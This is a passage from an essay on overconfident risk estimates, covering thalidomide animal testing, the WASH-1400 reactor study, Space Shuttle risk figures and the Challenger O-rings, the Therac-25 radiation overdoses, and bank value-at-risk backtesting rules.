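Part of the reason is cereblon, a protein that thalidomide binds to. In mice and rats it differs from the human version at two points, and *Thalidomide Inhibits Human iPSC Mesendoderm Differentiation by Modulating CRBN-dependent Degradation of SALL4* describes how these differences interfere with the drug's action. Some negative results also came from bad experiments. Thalidomide breaks down quickly in alkaline solution, so some researchers were probably injecting inactive breakdown products. Laboratory animals may also eat deformed young at night, before anyone counts them.

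*New insight into teratogenic effects of (S)-thalidomide in zebrafish embryos* (2025) notes that researchers had seen no birth defects in mice or rats before the drug went on sale. If Botting is right that nobody had given it to a pregnant animal, the lack of observed defects doesn't show what a test in pregnant animals would have found.

The result of testing thalidomide in pregnant animals would have depended on the species. With rabbits, Grünenthal would probably have seen the defects. With rats alone, as in the meprobamate study, it might have seen only smaller litters, and a researcher who examined the newborns without counting the dead fetuses could have passed the drug. *Thalidomide* (Kim and Scialli, 2011) reports that Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still doubted in April 1962 that thalidomide was responsible, partly because rat experiments had not produced comparable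 malformations. Rat results that left an expert doubtful during the epidemic could easily have reassured a manufacturer in 1956. Botting's case is therefore stronger as a criticism of a company that did no tests in pregnant animals than as a claim that any such test would have revealed the danger.

### Testing for harm in pregnancy today

The rules written after thalidomide deal with both problems. British guidelines of 1964 called for tests in a mouse or rat and in a rabbit, and told researchers to open the uterus the day before birth and count resorbed fetuses. In 1966 the FDA laid the basis for separate studies of fertility, malformations and the period around birth. The agency's current guidance, *S5(R3) Detection of Reproductive and Developmental Toxicity for Human Pharmaceuticals* (2021), is an international standard. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, describes the standard as requiring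 two species, typically a rodent and a non-rodent. A draft published by the EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, names the rat first and the rabbit second for studies of the embryo and fetus. Kim and Scialli doubt that routine use of a second species has improved testing, and note a suggestion that researchers might learn more from understanding one species thoroughly.

In its April 2025 *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, the FDA aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are drugs made from immune proteins. One reason it gives is TGN1412, an antibody that caused no apparent harm in monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose. In 2006 it caused life-threatening immune reactions in all six volunteers who received it.

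FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) lists developmental toxicity among the hazards for which validated alternatives do not yet exist, though developers are working on a chip that imitates tissue from the lining of the womb and the membranes around the fetus. Tests on human cells could avoid the species differences that make mice a poor guide to thalidomide, and the drug disturbs human stem cells as they begin to form embryonic tissue. But researchers who show that a new test detects thalidomide already know what damage to look for, as Somers did with his rabbits in 1962. The roadmap requires any new method to protect patients at least as well as the animal test it replaces, which for pregnancy means detecting kinds of damage that nobody has seen before.

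## Early reactor studies and the Space Shuttle: risk figures stated with too much confidence

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set out to calculate how often a reactor core would melt. No American commercial reactor had had such an accident, and nobody could test for one as the RAE had tested a Comet in its water tank. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in January 1975, published the results that October in the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A decade later, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight. Officials expressed more confidence in both figures than the evidence allowed, although the reactor figure came from three years of analysis and the Shuttle figure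 was based on very little.

### Event trees and fault trees

The reactor study combined two kinds of diagram that engineers had developed for defense and space projects. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows the consequences forward, branching wherever a safety system may either work or fail. Some of the branches end in a melted core. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system, such as emergency cooling, and traces it back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Analysts use fault trees to estimate how often each safety system fails, then multiply those estimates along the branches of the event tree.

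Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and the reactor has three emergency pumps, any one of which can keep the core cool. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts (100 × 100 × 100), and the core melts once in a billion years. Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a worker leaving a shared valve closed. All three then fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, and the core melts about once in a million years. A meltdown is now about a thousand times more likely, although each pump is as reliable as before.

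Failure records for single pumps would not reveal the difference, so an analyst has to think of the shared valve and add it to the fault tree. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25, for instance, left out software errors.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed the study with Saul Levine of the AEC's staff. Their team of about 60 people screened thousands of possible accident paths. Commercial reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record alone could not rule out a rate as high as one meltdown per 67 reactor-years, so the study's much lower figure depended almost entirely on the trees. The team also analyzed only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others.

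The executive summary gave little sense of how uncertain the study's estimates were. It rated 100 reactors about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor striking an American population center, and put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion per year. Notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty in the probabilities as a factor of five either way, which would put the probability of a core melt anywhere from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that some AEC officials had wanted the project to prove reactors safe, and that the summary's assurance "belied its underlying uncertainty".

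Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study an honest effort and its method sound. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty was larger than the factor of five the study had given. They could not say how much larger.

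One of the reviewers' examples concerned control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction. The study needed the chance that three neighboring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts, so three independent failures would coincide once in a trillion. As an upper limit, the team assumed that all three rods would fail in 1 percent of the cases where one did, which is once in a million attempts. It then took the geometric mean of the two figures, the square root of their product, and got one in a billion. An ordinary average of the two is about one in 2 million, or 500 times higher. There was no evidence for preferring either kind of average, and the reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The procedure distorted the final result less than this suggests. When the reviewers used operating experience to estimate how often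 the whole shutdown system would fail, their figure was only four or five times the study's.

The study also analyzed a real accident badly. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The last four working relief valves failed after five and a half hours. An earlier failure, when the reactor was hotter, would have been more dangerous. The study calculated a 63 percent chance of an earlier failure by treating the time of failure as random, but the valves failed because their shared air supply ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same mathematics, a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of gasoline would have a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next.

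Some of the study's errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, it gave little credit to operators' ability to improvise, which had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. The nuclear industry's defenders emphasized such errors. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. Yet it judged the error bars too small by a factor of 13. People who disagreed about how dangerous reactors were could therefore agree that the study had claimed too much precision.

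In 1975 an NRC press release called the study "soundly based and impressive". On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary. The commission also called the study's overall risk figure unreliable, though it still supported wider use of the method.

Less than ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. To its credit, the study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, whereas designers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The NRC had publicized the study's least reliable number but neglected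 some of its most useful conclusions, including this one. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the agency's research and regulation did not adequately reflect it.

### Predicted and observed core melts

The world's power reactors had accumulated 20,551 reactor-years of operation by January 2026, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. The study's rate implies about one core melt in that time, but five large reactors have had major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one in about 4,100 reactor-years, five times the predicted rate and close to the upper end of the study's error band.

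How strongly this counts against the prediction depends on whether the meltdowns were independent. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of five or more separate meltdowns by now would be only about 1 in 240. But a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, so it is fairer to count three accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 12. Three accidents suggest that the study's figure was too low, but they do not refute it.

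The comparison is loose in any case, because the study covered only the two types of water-cooled reactor then in use in the United States. The reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima were of those types, but Chernobyl's was a Soviet design that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction. The world total also includes gas-cooled, heavy-water and experimental reactors. A fair test would exclude Chernobyl and the operating years of all these other types. Counting smaller accidents, however, would raise the observed rate. Some fuel melted at Fermi 1, near Detroit, in 1966 and at Lucens, in Switzerland, in 1969, and the IAEA's database includes both reactors.

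The record is harder to reconcile with the industry's view that the study had exaggerated the risk. *WASH-1400* (1981), which compared the prediction with experience up to that time, concluded that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate. Even without Chernobyl, Fukushima makes that conclusion less convincing. A later NRC study of five plants acknowledged that earlier analysts had known less about common-cause failures, and advised caution about any core-damage figure below one in 100,000 per year.

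### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate, and the physicist Richard Feynman was a member. In an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared the estimates he had heard inside NASA. Working engineers thought a Shuttle would be lost about once in 100 flights, while managers thought once in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

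Feynman looked for evidence behind the managers' figure and found hardly any. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Each Shuttle used two such rockets. Feynman thought one in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and that NASA might do slightly better than one in 100 with great care. NASA officials replied that the failure record came from unmanned rockets, and that for a vehicle with a crew "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

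The Shuttle's flight record could not show whether the managers' or the engineers' risk estimate was right. It had flown 24 times without a loss, but a vehicle that fails on average once in 100 flights has a 79 percent chance of completing 24 flights safely. That record was therefore almost as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. Feynman's better argument was that a reliable vehicle should not keep having near failures, and the Shuttle had many.

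| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers before Challenger | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA in 1988, when flights resumed | 1 in 50 |
| NASA in 1998 | 1 in 254 |
| NASA in the early 2000s, before the loss of Columbia | 1 in 123 |
| Actual record, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |
| NASA's later reconstruction, flights 1 to 9 | 1 in 9 |
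| NASA's later reconstruction, flights 10 to 25 | 1 in 10 |

The official estimates from 1988 to the early 2000s, reported by The New York Times (2005), show that NASA grew more confident as flights succeeded and then somewhat less confident with newer assessments. The Shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39 percent at the engineers' rate.

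The last two rows come from a study by NASA's own safety office, as collectSPACE reported. *Shuttle Risk Progression* used a modern risk model and 30 years of knowledge about the vehicle to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Its figures are far higher than even the engineers' estimate. They may be somewhat too high, since at those rates NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of reaching Challenger's final launch without a loss. The numbers also vary with what one counts. Orr (2015), an analysis of the Shuttle's flight software, cites the same study as giving one in 12 for the first flight.

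A new rocket is often more dangerous than its risk analysis indicates. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that such analyses usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have exposed most of the early faults. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), by NASA staff, found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps rather than simply falling with experience, and could rise when the program gave up safety margin for better performance.

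NASA had been wary of such calculations for years. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) report that its early attempts gave very pessimistic results, and that it used the method much more after Challenger. Unlike the AEC, which had used a number to reassure the public, NASA preferred "engineering judgment." Feynman wondered why, if NASA relied on engineering judgment, its managers disagreed so widely with its engineers.

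### The night before the launch

Morton Thiokol made the boosters and shipped them in segments, which workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. On several flights, hot gas had eroded a ring or blown past it, which the design did not allow for.

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers spoke with NASA by telephone. Forecast temperatures were far below those of any earlier launch. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued that cold rubber would be slow to spring back and close the gap in the joint. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings were at about 53°F, and more gas blew past them than on any other flight. Thiokol recommended not launching below that temperature.

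One of NASA's booster managers said he was appalled by the recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. They also argued that cold could not be the whole explanation, because gas had blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. The engineers could not say how cold was too cold. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and after about half an hour the company withdrew its objection. Boisjoly later told the Rogers Commission that NASA normally required contractors to prove that a launch was safe, but that on this night the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. The burden of proof had also fallen on those who wanted to stop flying after the first Comet crash.

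The managers' argument about the 75°F flight was flawed because it considered only flights on which the rings had suffered damage. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the commission later plotted the undamaged flights as well, it showed that damage was more common at low temperatures. All four flights below 65°F had damaged rings in these joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA had recovered.

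Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, reanalyzed these 23 flights in 1989. They estimated the chance, p, that any one of the six joints would suffer damage at a given temperature in degrees Fahrenheit:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × temperature

At 75°F, the formula gives each joint about a 3 percent chance of damage. At 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger's launch, it gives 82 percent, or about five damaged joints out of six. Most damage did not cause a disaster, so they also estimated how often damage would make a joint fail completely. They concluded that the launch had at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic failure, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut this to about 2 percent, which is still 2,000 times the managers' figure.

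The 13 percent estimate is much less certain than the trend. No Shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the formula had to extend 22 degrees beyond the data, and the statistician Michael Lavine showed in 1991 that other reasonable models give quite different answers there. But NASA did not need a precise figure to postpone a launch by a day. Blaming the engineers alone for the missing graph is also unfair. Boisjoly and several co-authors later told one such critic, the graphics expert Edward Tufte, that the engineers did not have ring temperatures for every flight that night. The objection that this criticism relies on hindsight is weaker here than in the case of thalidomide, because the engineers had already named temperature as the danger.

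### Normalization of deviance

NASA had known about O-ring erosion since the Shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and Feynman describes how officials came to accept it. On the cold flight of January 1985, gas eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through. The beam has not broken, but engineers would call the crack a failure of the design because the beam was never meant to crack.

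He found the same habit among the people responsible for the main engines. Aviation rules counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks kept appearing, NASA began to count only complete blade breaks as failures, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, people gradually accept abnormal results as normal because no disaster has followed. Each time erosion was worse than expected, engineers and managers studied it, found remaining margin and approved the next flight through the official procedures. That flight's success then made the new level of damage seem acceptable. Vaughan argues that NASA's managers followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. Thiokol's engineers had signed many of the earlier approvals,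 and the night before the launch both sides followed the custom of demanding numbers for any technical claim.

The Rogers Commission had put more weight on pressure, concluding that Thiokol's management changed its position at NASA's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Charles Perrow later objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture draws attention away from power, since the people who wanted to launch could overrule the people who did not. Vaughan explains well why the Shuttle kept flying from 1981 to 1985, when few of those involved thought they were doing anything reckless, but pressure explains the final months better. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that a failed joint could kill a crew, so at least some engineers no longer accepted the damage as normal.

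The loss of Columbia gave Vaughan's theory more support. Foam from the fuel tank had struck Shuttles on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing during launch. The Shuttle broke apart on its return two weeks later, killing another seven people. The investigators compared NASA's treatment of the foam with its earlier treatment of the O-rings.

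## Therac-25: a radiation machine whose software was left out of the safety analysis

Like NASA's managers, AECL assigned a very low probability to a risk it had not measured. In March 1983 its engineers put the chance that the computer in their new cancer-treatment machine, the Therac-25, would select the wrong beam energy at 1 in 100 billion, and gave no reasons for the figure. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine massively overdosed six patients, including the woman in Yakima. Three died from the overdose or its complications. No official inquiry followed, so Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government files. They could not learn anything about the programmer's background.

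### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 produced a beam of electrons. For tumors near the surface, the electrons treated the patient directly, and magnets spread the beam to a safe strength. To reach deeper tissue, the machine fired the electrons at a target, which converted them into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed most of them, so X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode.

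A turntable carried the equipment for both modes, and the computer rotated the right set into the beam's path. In a third position, used with the beam off, a mirror and a light showed the operator where the beam would strike. If the computer set the current for X-rays while the turntable was in either of the other positions, an extremely strong beam would reach the patient with no target or filter in the way.

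The Therac-20, an earlier machine, also had two modes. AECL and a French partner had built it by adding a computer to a machine that already worked without one, and they kept its interlocks, which block the beam if something is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of these interlocks. Three switches signaled the turntable's position, but software controlled whether the beam could start.

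### How AECL produced its assurance

One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the code of an older machine, the Therac-6. AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20, apparently without its quality assurance manager's knowledge. The manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use". AECL had done a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and did the rest of its testing by running the whole machine. Even 2,700 hours without a dangerous error would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that such errors occur less than once in about 900 hours under the same conditions.

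The 1983 analysis was a fault tree, the kind of diagram that the reactor study had used. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and stated that "any residual software errors are not included in the analysis". It counted only computer failures caused by faulty parts or random electrical disturbances. Yet the tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ for "Computer selects wrong mode". Anyone who read these figures without the assumptions would have thought they covered every way the computer could go wrong.

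The analysts also noted, correctly, that software does not wear out, but a programming error is present from the first day and can cause harm whenever the right circumstances occur. Leveson argues in *Medical Devices* that AECL confused reliability with safety. The software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. A machine that gives one fatal dose in 10,000 treatments is 99.99 percent reliable, but no hospital would knowingly use it.

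### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivered about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates because the faults produced very different amounts of radiation on different machines.

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose, in rads | AECL's explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 | The suspected fault was impossible |
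| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Probably a faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | An overdose was impossible |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | An overdose was impossible; perhaps an electric shock |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | A software error, once the hospital had reproduced it |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | A second software error |

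In Marietta the patient told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. Engineers called back three days later and said it could not. AECL later maintained that nobody had told it of the injury before it received a lawsuit in March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". The patient had sued in November 1985, and Leveson and Turner conclude that some AECL administrators must have known of the accident by then.

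In Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P, for "proceed", four times as the machine kept stopping. Pressing P was standard practice because the Therac-25 often stopped for harmless reasons. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected one of the turntable switches, and changed the switches and software so that a single bad switch could no longer give the computer the wrong turntable position. It then told hospitals that the change had made the machine safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But AECL wrote in its final report to the FDA that it could not "be firm on the exact cause of the accident". BOAC had similarly put its Comets back into service in 1954 after modifying them to address causes nobody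 had confirmed.

Leveson suspects that AECL had combined a typical failure rate for a switch, 1 in 100,000, with the failure rates of other protections. Even if that calculation was correct, it applied only to the switches. The claim still affected how people judged the next injury. The Yakima hospital's physicist later explained that, with such an improvement in safety, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". AECL also cited the figure when it told the hospital that an overdose was impossible.

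A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL to install one. The device would have helped whether the switch or the software was at fault, but AECL did not install one at the time. The bureau also wanted certain malfunctions to end the treatment altogether. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

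### Eight seconds at Tyler

The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before the first serious accident. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key to keep the other entries. AECL had added this use of the return key after operators complained that entering a treatment took too long. Her quick correction exposed an error in the program:

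1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program marked data entry as complete. One routine had already begun preparing an X-ray beam, which included setting several magnets. This took about eight seconds.
2. The routine was supposed to watch for changes while it waited. Because of a programming mistake, it stopped watching after the first of several short delays.
3. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up.
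4. A separate routine read the new entry and turned the turntable to the electron position.
5. The first routine finished setting the magnets, found data entry marked as complete, and moved on without reading the mode again. The beam settings were still those for X-rays.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which two processes happen to act. The software apparently did not check that the beam settings matched the turntable.

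The screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units, instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it, so they gave a low reading. The hospital's manuals did not explain the message, and the operator's training had left her believing that an overdose was virtually impossible. She pressed P to resume treatment. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later.

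AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineering firm found none. The hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who received a fatal dose to the side of his face.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service immediately. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and together they eventually got Malfunction 54 to appear again. They found that it depended on how fast they edited the prescription. Hager needed practice before he could type quickly enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he couldn't reproduce the error, and succeeded only after Hager told him to type faster.

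A tester who typed slowly could have repeated the procedure thousands of times without seeing the error. Operators typed faster with practice, so the danger grew as a hospital gained experience with the machine. Two years of safe treatment at Tyler were therefore weak evidence that the third would be safe. AECL may have had an earlier clue. Its quality control manager testified that two clinics had found a "cursor up" problem in the machine's service mode in 1985, and that AECL thought it had fixed it. Leveson and Turner could not determine whether that problem was related to the Tyler accidents.

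### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same error. He had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and that the trouble then disappeared for months. Students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented with their editing sequences and traced the blown fuses to the error that had killed the patients in Tyler. When the error occurred on the Therac-20, separate circuits that monitored the beam kept it from turning on.

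The older machine's good safety record depended on both its software and its interlocks, so the record no longer applied when AECL reused the software without all of the interlocks. Leveson and Turner argue more generally that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs. The same code that blew fuses on the older machine in Chicago killed patients in Tyler. The blown fuses were a warning, but because the interlocks kept the fault from doing harm, its cause apparently went unnoticed for years.

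### A counter that returned to zero

AECL's first remedy, in April 1986, was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the key's contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. On 2 May it declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. Hospitals kept using the Therac-25 while AECL and the agency negotiated.

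On 17 January 1987 a patient in Yakima was due to receive 86 rads. The operator had put the turntable in the mirror position to check the patient's alignment. While the machine waited to begin, its program ran a setup test several hundred times, adding 1 to a counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command just as the counter returned to zero. The beam came on at full energy, struck the mirror and scattered into the patient, who already had terminal cancer and died in April.

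AECL corrected the error by setting the counter to a fixed value instead of adding to it. Ed Miller of the FDA thought the same error had probably caused the Hamilton overdose, which would mean the changes to the switches had not solved the problem. Leveson and Turner also think software was the more likely cause, but say nobody can determine which error was responsible for any of the first three overdoses.

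"An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents" argues that fixing individual errors could never have made the machine safe, because complex software will always contain another one. The second Yakima accident supports this argument. According to an FDA report, an AECL manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented it, had AECL installed them. Those changes did not correct the counter error, which nobody had discovered yet, but they included a circuit that would shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

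### The FDA and the users

The FDA did not test the Therac-25 or review it in depth before it went on sale. AECL only had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. After that, the agency relied on reports of problems, which American hospitals had no duty to send until Congress changed the law in 1990. Manufacturers did have to report serious injuries, but *Medical Devices* (1989), testimony from Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that only about 25 percent of those the FDA expected to hear from reported in any given year. The GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (1989) found that nearly half of the most serious recalls had no such report on file when the FDA assessed the danger. The agency first heard of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department.

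AECL revised its plan five times and issued the final version in July 1987. When the FDA repeatedly asked for a software test plan, AECL replied that no single plan existed. One set of test results it eventually submitted appeared to show that the correction for the Tyler error did not work. AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. After the second Yakima accident, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and the halt lasted until August. An FDA official wrote that even if the latest correction worked, he was "not convinced that there are not other software glitches".

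Hospitals also put pressure on AECL. A Vancouver clinic had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. When users complained that AECL told them too little, it answered that it did not want to spread rumors and had no policy to "keep things quiet". In March 1987 users, regulators and AECL met and agreed on a list of changes in a single day. The final plan included the independent turntable sensor that the Canadians had asked for in 1985.

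Leveson and Turner call the FDA's response impressive, given how little experience it had with computerized devices. But the agency can be criticized for allowing routine treatment to continue for nine months after declaring the machine defective. Withdrawing the machine would have interrupted cancer treatment, and Leveson and Turner say there is no simple rule for when to forbid a device that also saves lives. Still, the agency could have insisted on hardware protection sooner, since users and Canadian officials had already proposed it.

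### What had changed by 2017

Leveson (2017) judged in *The Therac-25* that many of the same problems remained. Engineers still replaced hardware protections with software, and companies still assumed that reused software was safe. Computers now had enough memory to keep the detailed logs that the Therac-25 could not, but they often recorded so much data that people noticed a problem only after an accident. Leveson called the FDA's later follow-through weak and criticized the agency for emphasizing accident reporting over prevention. Overdoses from other radiation machines had continued.

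Leveson was especially critical of numerical risk assessments. In every software accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, someone had used such an assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. But her cases were all accidents, so they leave out assessments that proved right and cannot be used to estimate how often such assessments are wrong.

As an alternative, she recommended the US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify and therefore excludes predicted probabilities. Before the program began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years. In the 54 years after that, it lost none that the program covered. At the old rate it would have lost about 18, so luck is not a plausible explanation. However, the program's other rules or improvements in submarines could explain the change,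 rather than the ban on probabilities.

The reviewers of the reactor study had taken the milder position of criticizing the numbers but keeping the method. AECL's second safety analysis, begun after the accidents, gives that position some support. This time AECL assumed that software would fail once in 10,000 hours. If the 1983 figure for selecting the wrong energy was also per hour, the new rate was 10 million times higher. Leveson and Turner doubted that one rate could fit every kind of software error, but agreed that the fault tree was useful for showing which combinations of failures could cause harm. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The inspection gave little confidence in the routines that spread the beam and selected its energy, so AECL added interlocks that worked without the computer.

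## Bank risk models before the 2008 financial crisis

AECL's first safety analysis gave very low probabilities because it left out software errors. Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, some large banks had reassuring risk figures for a similar reason. The Swiss bank UBS held about $50 billion of securities built mostly from American mortgages, and its internal reports showed almost no risk from them. By mid-2008 it had written off $21.7 billion on these securities.

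Two forms of certification supported the bank's confidence. Regulators let large banks measure their own trading risk with models that passed a regular test, and private rating agencies gave the securities their highest grade, AAA.

### Value-at-risk and the 250-day test

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is an estimate of how much a bank's trading positions could lose over a set period, at a stated level of confidence. If a bank's one-day VaR is $10 million at 99 percent confidence, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. VaR does not measure how much more the bank could lose on that day.

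In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, let banks use their own VaR models to set their capital for trading risk. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before a bank fails. The committee had proposed a standard method in 1993, but the industry asked to use in-house models, according to the BIS, which hosts the committee. A bank had to hold capital of about three times its ten-day VaR, so a model that gave lower figures saved it money.

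Supervisors were to check the models by backtesting. Under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank compared its one-day value-at-risk (VaR) with its trading results over the last 250 days and counted the "exceptions", the days on which it lost more than its VaR. Up to four exceptions put the model in a green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine put it in a yellow zone, where the committee explicitly placed the burden on the bank to show that its model was sound, and the bank generally had to hold more capital if it could not. Ten or more put it in a red zone, where the multiplier used to set the bank's capital requirement rose from three to four.

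An accurate 99 percent model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. If p is the chance of an exception on any one day, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the chances for zero to four exceptions shows how often a model passes without question.

| Share of days the model really covers | Average exceptions in 250 days | Chance of four or fewer |
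|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% |

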